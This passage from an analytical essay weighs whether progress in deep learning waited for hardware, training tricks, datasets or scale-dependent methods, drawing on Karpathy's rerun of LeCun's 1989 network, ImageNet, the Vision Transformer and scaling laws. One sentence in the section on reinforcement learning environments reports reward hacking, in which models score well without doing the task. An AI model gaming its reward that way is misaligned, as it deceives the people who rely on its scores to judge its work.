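Schmidhuber has a stake in whether old ideas needed only faster machines. If they did, most of the credit belongs to whoever published them first, and he has campaigned for years to have his group recognised as first in many cases. He says that writing this history seems to imply a "conflict of interest", since it gives his own team's work a prominent place. His dates are easy to check against the publications. But whether a 1991 network and a transformer are the same idea depends on how loosely one describes them, as with Rumsey's and Fulton's steamboats, and he has good reason to prefer the loose description.

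### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to test how much better it would have done if its designer had known what researchers learned over the next 33 years. His laptop completed the original three-day training in about 90 seconds. He kept the small network and training set, and added modern methods one after another.

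Karpathy first changed the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. LeCun's network had ten outputs, one per digit, and training pushed the correct one towards +1 and the others towards −1. Karpathy turned the outputs into probabilities and used cross-entropy loss, which rises as the probability given to the correct digit falls. He then replaced the basic training procedure with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and keeps the parameters small.

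By this point the network made no mistakes on its training images but still misclassified many new ones, so it was memorising. Karpathy therefore used data augmentation, shifting the images by up to one pixel so that the network trained on slightly different copies. Finally he added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend on any few of them. At the same time he changed the units from tanh, which squeezes every value through an S-shaped curve, to ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

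| Version of the network | Test error | Digits misread out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 4.09% | 82 |
| + cross-entropy loss | 4.38% | 87 |
| + AdamW | 3.59% | 72 |
| + shifted images | 2.19% | 43 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 1.59% | 32 |
| 1989 method, about seven times more data | 2.74% | 54 |
| All the modern methods, about seven times more data | 1.25% | 24 |

Chance alone could move a count of about 80 errors by nine or so in either direction, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart. The shifted images and dropout made a clear difference. Together, the modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors without a larger network or any new data.

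The modern methods did need longer training, 80 passes instead of 23. Karpathy estimates that this would have raised the 1989 training time from three days to almost twelve, which a research group could have managed. Training on the extra data would have taken much longer. Karpathy's run used 50,000 images and 100 passes, about thirty times as many training steps as the original, which would have meant about three months on the Sun workstation. It also removed only a third of the errors. For this task, then, LeCun's group mainly lacked know-how. The gains from the methods and the data also overlapped. Once the modern methods were in place, seven times more data removed only eight more errors, compared with 28 without those methods.

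The comparison with 1989 is approximate. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking MNIST digits to the old size and drawing random samples. He also had to guess some details the 1989 paper leaves out. His rebuilt network misread 82 digits, while LeCun's misread 102. This gap is larger than the effect of some of the changes he tested. Comparisons among his own versions are more reliable because they use the same substitute data.

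Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. He tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that has done very well on large image collections, but it could not match the old convolutional network at this size. He noted that many other inventions of the past three decades matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

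### Were the machines missing, or the tricks?

The rerun supports an objection to the hardware story. If a few changes that needed little extra computation could have removed more than half the errors in 1989, perhaps researchers were waiting for those changes rather than for the machines. Several such changes arrived at about the same time as graphics cards. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that deep networks train much better if the random starting values of the parameters suit the size of each layer. In 2013, Sutskever and colleagues trained deep and recurrent networks using ordinary gradient descent with carefully tuned momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. They concluded that earlier attempts had probably failed because of poor starting values. LeCun credits ReLU and dropout with making it possible to train networks of about a dozen layers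 from labelled data alone.

The 2010 digit experiment by Cireşan and colleagues is a partial test, because it used almost none of this. Their networks had tanh units and were trained without momentum, dropout or pretraining on unlabelled data, yet they set a record. The researchers concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected future progress to come from combining both.

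The test is weaker than it looks. Cireşan and colleagues drew the starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, without adjusting for layer size. Glorot and Bengio's rule sets the limit for each layer at √(6 / (inputs + outputs)). For the layers of the best digit network, this gives limits between about 0.04 and 0.11, so the group's single range, whether by luck or by experience, was close to the recommended one for most layers. The group also used a technique that was far from trivial: they stretched, rotated and distorted the training digits afresh before every pass. They say this is why a network with 12 million parameters did not simply memorise 60,000 images. Simard's group had introduced the most important of these distortions in 2003.

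In Cireşan and colleagues' 2011 paper, shifting the training images reduced error on the CIFAR-10 photographs far more than extra compute did, even though the group was arguing for hardware. With unaltered training images, their network's error was 28.87 per cent. Shifting the images by up to 5 per cent cut it to 20.26 per cent and made each pass only a fifth longer. The group then made the layers three times as wide, which made each pass almost five times as long and cut the error only to 19.51 per cent. A still wider network did no better.

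Some of the missing tricks were also old. Fukushima had used ReLUs in 1969, and Schmidhuber traces dropout to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson that added randomness to the parameters. Researchers could have tried either trick decades earlier, but they had little reason to think it would matter.

The best reply from defenders of the hardware explanation is that researchers need experiments to find out which ideas matter. Karpathy could test a change in a few minutes. At 90 seconds each, a hundred trials take two and a half hours, but they would have taken most of a year on the Sun workstation. Cireşan and colleagues say they wrote their software to train large networks "within days instead of months" and compare many designs. They also needed to repeat runs. When they trained the same NORB network a hundred times from different random starting values, its error ranged from 1.72 to 3.69 per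 cent, so a researcher who could run each version only once could not have detected an improvement of a few tenths of a point. Those hundred runs would have taken about two years on an ordinary processor.

In Karpathy's rerun of LeCun's 1989 network, the largest single gain came from shifting the images by a pixel, in a run of 60 passes through the data. In 1989 that run would have taken about eight days, which LeCun's group could have managed.

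Other tricks help only in networks that early researchers could not train. In 1991 Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter showed that the error signal in backpropagation tends to shrink or grow exponentially as it passes back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, it is about 500 times weaker after nine layers, and longer training might make up for that. After a hundred layers it is about 10^30 times weaker, and no amount of computing will help. Methods that preserve the signal therefore matter little in shallow networks but are essential in very deep ones. ReLU shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Karpathy found that it made no substantial difference by itself in the 1989 network, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a larger convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh units. At Schmidhuber's rate of progress, computing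 takes almost four years to become six times cheaper.

Dropout increases the compute needed for training. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that it roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed, but that the network overfitted badly without it. A method that improves accuracy but requires extra training becomes more attractive as training gets cheaper, even if the idea has been around for years.

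How much the tricks explain therefore depends on the task. On the machines of 1989, know-how could have brought most of the improvement in reading digits, but not in classifying ImageNet. AlexNet's training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, almost eight million times as much as LeCun's network, and would have taken the Sun workstation some 60,000 years. Tricks that saved 99.9 per cent of the compute would still have left 60 years of training. But a group that had two GTX 580 cards in 2012 and knew nothing of ReLU, dropout or image shifting would probably not have won either. In terms of the six-step argument, nobody could succeed below a certain level of compute, but "any competent group" that reached it also needed to know the tricks or have time to find them.

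### A recurrent design reworked for parallel chips

Sometimes the missing trick is a change that makes an old method fit new chips. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Leo Feng and colleagues made such a change to the LSTM and to a simpler relative from 2014, the gated recurrent unit. At each step, the gated recurrent unit updates its memory h by mixing the old memory with a new candidate value c:

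h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × c_t

The gate z, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to replace with c, the candidate new memory. In the original design, the network uses the old memory to calculate both z and c. It therefore must finish step 499 before it starts step 500, which leaves most of a graphics processor's thousands of parallel operations unused.

Feng and colleagues made z and c depend only on the current input. The processor can then calculate all of them at once, and each step takes the simple form h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t, with a and b already known. Two steps of this form combine into one of the same form:

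h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

The computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so 512 steps take nine rounds. Feng and colleagues report that training on sequences of that length became 175 times faster. In their small experiments, the simplified networks performed about as well as more recent designs, but these results don't establish how LSTMs compare with transformers at large scale.

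The change would have made little sense on the serial processors of the 1990s, because the network loses the ability to consult its memory when deciding what to remember and would have gained little speed in return. Parallel chips make the change worthwhile, but researchers did not find it as soon as they had such chips. James Bradbury and colleagues published a similar modification of recurrent networks in 2016, nine years after the release of CUDA.

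## Datasets as a separate trigger

Developers get compute at different times because each buys what it can afford, but a public dataset is available to everyone from the day its creators put it online. In the lead-time formula, T is the date on which a developer has the last of the three things it needs: compute, data and model size. If a public dataset comes last, T is the same for every developer, and only differences in know-how can put one ahead of another. If a private dataset comes last, two developers with identical chips can reach T years apart, and one of them may never get that dataset.

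Data also fits awkwardly into the last of the six steps, which contrasts compute with secrecy. A developer can buy some data, as it does chips, but can also keep data secret, as it does a method.

### Six advances and the age of their datasets

The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made the case for data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, a website where scientists answered a yearly question. He compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six famous advances.

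| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster chess games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from Google Web and News | 0 |
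| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |

The algorithms' ages total 109 years and average 18.2, while the datasets' ages total 16 years and average 2.7. Wissner-Gross gives the averages as about eighteen and less than three, and calls the second interval about six times shorter, though the unrounded figure is nearly seven. He suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that key algorithms often lie "latent" in the literature until a large, good dataset arrives.

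The arithmetic is fine, but he dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He dated each algorithm from its first proposal, although in five of the six cases the system used what he calls a "variant", and each dataset from the version that the system used. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were updated the year before, although Wikipedia opened in 2001. Google gathered its translation data in the year of the advance, so the age is zero. If we date Watson's data from 2001 and the two neural networks from their own designs, which were new in 2014 for GoogLeNet and two years old for DeepMind's form of Q-learning, the average age becomes 10.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 years for datasets, and the ratio falls to 2.5.

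GPT-3, which came after the essay, shows how much the rule for dating a dataset matters. Its transformer design was three years old in 2020. Most of its text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That dataset was about twelve years old counting from the archive's beginnings, but only about one year old counting from the last pages OpenAI used.

Some of the datasets were also new at the time of the advance because they were the benchmarks used to measure it. GoogLeNet's advance was a score on ImageNet, so it could not have come before ImageNet existed. The interval between dataset and advance would be short even if something other than data had delayed the advance.

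Wissner-Gross chose six successes and did not count the datasets that did not lead to advances. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts more than 500 datasets, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. With so many datasets, an advance at almost any date would have come soon after the release of one. He also gave no dates for hardware. IBM redesigned Deep Blue's chess chips for the 1997 match, so by his reasoning the chips are more likely to have been the limiting factor than the collection of games, which was six years old.

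Deep Blue is the least convincing of the six cases. Once its hand-prepared openings ran out, the program used the 700,000 games to favour opening moves that grandmasters had played. It otherwise relied on search and its evaluation features, and did not learn chess from the games. The games probably helped, but it is hard to believe that IBM was waiting for them.

A better test keeps the data constant and changes the algorithm. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros described one in a lecture, according to Andrei Mihai's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. His group had guessed where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a large collection and copying its location. Researchers at Google later did better with a neural network, but they also used more photographs. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to try the simple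 method on the larger collection, and it did about as well as the network. This is one reviewer's recollection of one task, but the test separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, which a comparison of dates cannot do.

Efros gave another example, which is relevant to multiple discovery. Around 2000, three different algorithms found faces in photographs about equally well. He credited the training data, because researchers had realised that the programs also needed pictures without faces. If he is right, better data let several groups reach the same capability by different methods.

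### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues first released ImageNet in 2009. As *Datasets* recounts, they took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and looked for pictures of each on search engines and the photo site Flickr. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to check that each picture matched its category. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part over several years. The first release had about 5,000 categories with some 600 pictures each, and the collection eventually grew to 14 million pictures. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories, including 118 breeds of dog.

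This is close to an ideal test of simultaneous arrival. Every group could get the contest data in 2010, and the GTX 580 graphics card went on sale that November for about $500. From then on, any group with $1,000 for two cards could have the data and compute behind AlexNet, Krizhevsky's winning network of 2012. Yet nobody won with a convolutional network in 2011. One group succeeded after nearly two years, and many others followed after seeing its result. Few groups were trying, as a defender of the six steps could point out, but step 3 sets no minimum number of groups that must try.

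The winners may have benefited from a much smaller dataset that they had helped to make. In August 2008, students at a summer school of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) sorted tiny pictures from the web into classes, using a procedure that Krizhevsky and Rob Fergus had written. One result was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. The University of Toronto put it online for free.

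Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, studied what such open labelled datasets contributed to deep learning. They interviewed seven people and surveyed researchers whose papers referred to the CIFAR datasets. Of these researchers, 295 replied, just under a tenth of those they could reach. They also analysed citations to 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that named at least one labelled dataset in the title, abstract or keywords.

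The interviewees described CIFAR-10 as a bridge between MNIST, whose handwritten digits had become too easy, and ImageNet, which was too big for quick experiments. Yoshua Bengio said that work on CIFAR-10 uncovered tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky could then apply to ImageNet. Fergus was not sure that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10.

If a network does the same work for each pixel, one training pass through ImageNet takes nearly 1,300 times as much compute as one through CIFAR-10. The pictures AlexNet took in had about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, and ImageNet has 1.3 million training pictures, compared with 50,000. Souza and colleagues estimate a far larger gap, with human accuracy taking 10^21 FLOP on CIFAR-10 and 10^26 on ImageNet. Their figures are hard to trust, because they say in one place that a laptop would need 230 days to match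 people on CIFAR-10 and in another that it would need about ten seconds.

The citation analysis compared papers of the same year, field and type of publication, and adjusted for factors such as the number of authors and the share who worked at companies. Between 2010 and 2014, papers that named only CIFAR-10 received about twice as many scientific citations as papers that used neither it nor ImageNet. ImageNet papers received 81 per cent more than papers that used neither. From 2015, CIFAR-10's advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, while ImageNet's was still 47 per cent. By the end of 2014, networks had passed human accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it could no longer show which of two good methods was better. In patent citations, CIFAR-10 kept an advantage of about 47 per cent after 2014, though the statistical evidence is weak.

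These numbers fit the idea that small datasets matter most while compute is scarce, but do not establish it. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive. Strong groups may have preferred CIFAR-10, and only 1,734 of the papers date from the early period. The dataset's creators gave no interviews, and five of the seven people interviewed had links to CIFAR, which also helped fund the study.

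If the interviewees are right, CIFAR-10 let groups test ideas they could not yet afford to exploit. It also increased the number of groups that could look for new methods, since anyone could download it and run experiments on a cheap machine. Both effects make multiple discovery more likely, even without any change in hardware.

### The Vision Transformer and Google's private photographs

Private data can have the opposite effect. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a language model treats a token. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The model has almost none of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, so it has to learn them from examples.

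The group, at Google, pre-trained networks of different sizes on one of three datasets and then fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on the task of interest. Two of the datasets were public: the ImageNet contest set, with 1.3 million pictures, and ImageNet-21k, with 14 million. The third, JFT-300M, had 303 million pictures and belonged to Google. Accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning was as follows:

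| Vision Transformer | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Pre-trained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (86 million parameters) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Large (307 million) | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| Huge (632 million) | – | 85.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the Vision Transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. Training on JFT-300M reversed the order. After refinements, the best Vision Transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy, against 87.54 for a leading convolutional network that Google had pre-trained on the same images. It also needed about a quarter of the processor time. In a more controlled comparison on JFT-300M, Vision Transformers matched convolutional networks with a quarter to half the compute.

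Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Vision Transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of JFT-300M to find the dataset size at which their ranking changes. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The same happened with a larger pair.

A rival in 2020 with all of Google's chips but none of its private photographs could have tested the transformer on ImageNet, seen it underperform, and reasonably dropped the idea. On ImageNet-21k the rival would have got a good result, but extra compute would have helped very little, since moving from the Large to the Huge network gained nothing there. On Google's private JFT-300M dataset, the same step added almost a full point. Equal compute would therefore not have given the two developers equal results, and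 it might not even have led them to the same method.

Something like this had happened already. Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, had published what Dosovitskiy and colleagues call a "very similar" model earlier. It used patches of two by two pixels, which made it practical only for small pictures, and they did not show that it could beat the best convolutional networks. Two groups had much the same idea, and the one with the private dataset and the larger computers found out what it was good for. (The patch size mattered too, so data cannot take all the credit.)

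The advantage from private data did not last long once Google had published the method. In December 2020, two months after the paper, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a network of the Base design on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1 per cent, mainly through heavier data augmentation and better training settings. Google's photographs had raised the Base network from 77.9 to 84.2 per cent, so better training recovered about five of those six points without them. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also stand in for missing data. But Touvron's group already knew that the design was worth pursuing. A rival that had seen only its own disappointing result on ImageNet would have had much less reason to look for better training methods.

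### Checkable tasks for language models

Valuable data can move from public to private hands as a field becomes profitable. In 1988 speech researchers could get a first version of TIMIT, a collection of about five hours of recordings from 630 speakers, on a CD-ROM. The large technology companies now use their own recordings, and *Datasets* reports that no major open benchmark would support training a competitive system.

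For language models, the newest kind of training data is the reinforcement learning environment, software in which a model attempts a task and a checker scores the result. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces what scored well. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (November 2026) gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for grading slides. A vendor might hire consultants and designers to write the rubric. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code, along with its bugs and the engineers' fixes.

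*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on 18 interviews with people at AI laboratories and environment companies. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and the number based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, is now growing quickly. The FAQ also cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

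Some environments are public and so reach every developer at once, as ImageNet did. *RLVE* (2025) introduced 400 environments that automatically check answers to problems such as multiplication, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. *Endless Terminals* (2026) cites a hub run by the company Prime Intellect where anyone can share environments. Problems with exact answers are the easiest to share because a short program can generate and check them, while office work is much harder to package.

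Many others are for sale. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 vendors. It put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run. Price alone would therefore not create a gap between well-funded rivals.

Rivals use the same suppliers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell training data, including some environments, to Chinese laboratories, and estimated the sales at roughly half a billion dollars. It is unclear how much of that was for environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that the $500 million a year that *Forbes* reported for the six largest Chinese laboratories covers data labelling in general, and that nobody has estimated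 spending on environments separately. Rivals that share a supplier may still receive different data, because a developer can order an environment to its own design, and its contract may stop the vendor from selling the same one to anybody else. A developer that builds its own environments need not share them.

This later stage of training can produce models that perform differently even when developers start from the same base model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments, starting from the same open base model as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Their model beat Nvidia's on every evaluation when each ran in its better configuration. This result can't be attributed to the environments alone, because Zarov and colleagues also used a new training method in which groups of agents share one reward.

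Two developers with the same environment may get different results. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which models score well without doing the task, as a top concern, and preventing it takes many rounds of revision. Results also depend on compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a training run uses $480 of compute per task, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using a task five times costs $2,400, or $24 million for 10,000 tasks. Mechanize sells environments and wants customers to pay for good ones, and a laboratory's own cost per token is probably lower than $15 per million. Even so, a developer with little compute could not afford to use the same tasks as heavily.

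Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to produce training data, thinks data will be the tighter constraint. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into something a program can grade. Even someone who has watched a person do a job well can't easily tell whether another approach would have turned out better or worse. He expects AI labs to need more than $100 billion of targeted data collection in the coming years. Ho has an obvious interest in that forecast. But if he is roughly right, a rival could not catch up with a developer that has spent a year building reliable graders for a field such as laboratory biology just by buying the same chips.

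## Methods whose advantage grows with scale

Google's Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks on small datasets and better on large ones. Rankings can also reverse as compute grows, so a researcher who compares two methods using little compute may reasonably reject the one that every developer of large models will later want. A method is scale-dependent if the proportion of compute it saves changes with scale. If deep learning's important methods are scale-dependent, an idea can look useless for years and then quickly become valuable to all the large developers.

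### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older method's performance. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C), where f(C) is the gain. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute, and a gain of 0.1 means it needs ten times as much.

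To find out how f changes with C, we need a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute grows. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss, which is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor, called the irreducible loss. The part above the floor is the reducible loss, and it tends to follow a power law:

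old method: reducible loss = aC^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = a′C^(−α′)

The constants a and a′ set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and α′ set how fast it falls. Since the new method uses only C / f(C), the two perform equally when

aC^(−α) = a′ × (C / f(C))^(−α′)

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the new method saves the same proportion at every scale. If α′ is larger than α, the gain keeps growing. With α/α′ = 0.75, for example, it grows as the fourth root of compute, so 10^8 times more compute raises it 100-fold. Suppose that two such methods break even at 10^18 FLOP:

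| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 |
| 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 100 |

A group working at 10^14 FLOP would probably drop the new method after finding that it needs ten times the compute of the old one, but a developer working at 10^26 FLOP could hardly compete without it.

The function f(C) takes the old method's budget as its input. For a rival still using the old method to match a leader, the relevant input is the leader's budget, C′. The multiplier then grows as C′^(α′/α − 1), and the exponent in this example is one third rather than one quarter. Each thousandfold increase in the leader's budget therefore makes the rival's disadvantage ten times larger.

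### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues obtained somewhat higher but broadly consistent rates from benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Such estimates treat the gain as a single factor that grows with time and do not identify which methods produced it.

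Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They changed one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
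| AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU units | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training step | under 1.05 |

None of these changes halved the compute on its own, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The group built a "Retro" Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Undoing one improvement in a system built around it exaggerates its contribution. Gundlach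 and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T.

They then included rough estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, a factor of 3 for better data, and a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined factor to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

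Scale-dependence could explain much of the rest. The group trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each family's reducible loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 therefore hardly affected the exponent, while the switch from LSTM to Transformer made it much larger.

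With these exponents, α/α′ is 0.72 and the gain grows as C^0.28. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to get from the first loss to the second, and 100^0.28 is about 3.6, which matches the rise from 7.9 to 29. Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77. Earlier estimates were similar, at 60 in the 2024 study of historical models and 20 to 50 in another study at around 10^19 FLOP.

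Extending them to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the following reconstruction:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated on the logarithm. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap might come from data, tokenisation, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

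At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that a decade of Moore's law would bring. The same published methods have therefore helped developers with large budgets far more than groups with small ones.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute their developer used, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year as compute increases, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The growth involves no new ideas, so a curve that seems to show a steady flow of them may partly reflect rising compute.

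### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. For a given amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with 100 times more compute would make its model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, which in this case means tenfold each. This is called "Chinchilla scaling" after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

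Later studies traced the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments. The models were small, and the parameter count left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. At every scale, Kaplan's group also used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises from near zero.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following the older rule. They assumed that the formula from Hoffmann's group is correct, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

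loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Under this formula, both rules choose the same model at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so an experiment near 10^19 FLOP would hardly have shown the older rule's mistake. The rules diverge as compute grows. The older rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and about 11 times as much at GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe was used. OpenAI did not follow the rule closely for GPT-3. The rule would have given a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula suggests that GPT-3 used about three times as much compute as it needed, much less than 11 times.

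This gain required no new chips or new type of network. A large budget did not correct the mistake and made it more expensive. Before DeepMind published the better rule, a developer that already knew it could have matched a rival with several times its compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The formula for training compute gives about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the largest Transformer in these experiments and about 10^17 for the largest LSTM. The 29-fold gap corresponds to an LSTM trained with roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP, so even that figure seems to be extrapolated slightly beyond the data. If budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, as the group assumes, those of 2017 were around 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which is a moderate extrapolation. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the compute of the largest run in the experiments.

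Over that distance, a small error in the slopes greatly changes the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which also moved the curves within the measured range, gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithm of the gain throughout. The ranking of causes is therefore more secure than the size of the gain, provided that the power laws continue to hold.

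The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. It had a single layer, whereas the Transformers gained layers as they grew. The group also tested a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse at every size and had a flatter slope, but that does not show how deep LSTMs behave at a thousand times the compute. During training, the LSTM's error signal travelled back only 32 tokens, while a Transformer could use all 128 tokens of each passage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap or even change its slope.

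Other features of the experiment probably favour the LSTM. The passages are only 128 tokens long, so the LSTM's weakness at remembering distant text matters less. An ordinary LSTM also uses a graphics processor poorly, which a count of operations doesn't capture. The Transformer's advantage was larger when measured in training time than in FLOP.

Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. But several groups have found little difference in scaling exponents between network designs, and some theorists think the exponent depends mostly on the data. There is reasonable support for the claim that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

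### Did large budgets steer the research?

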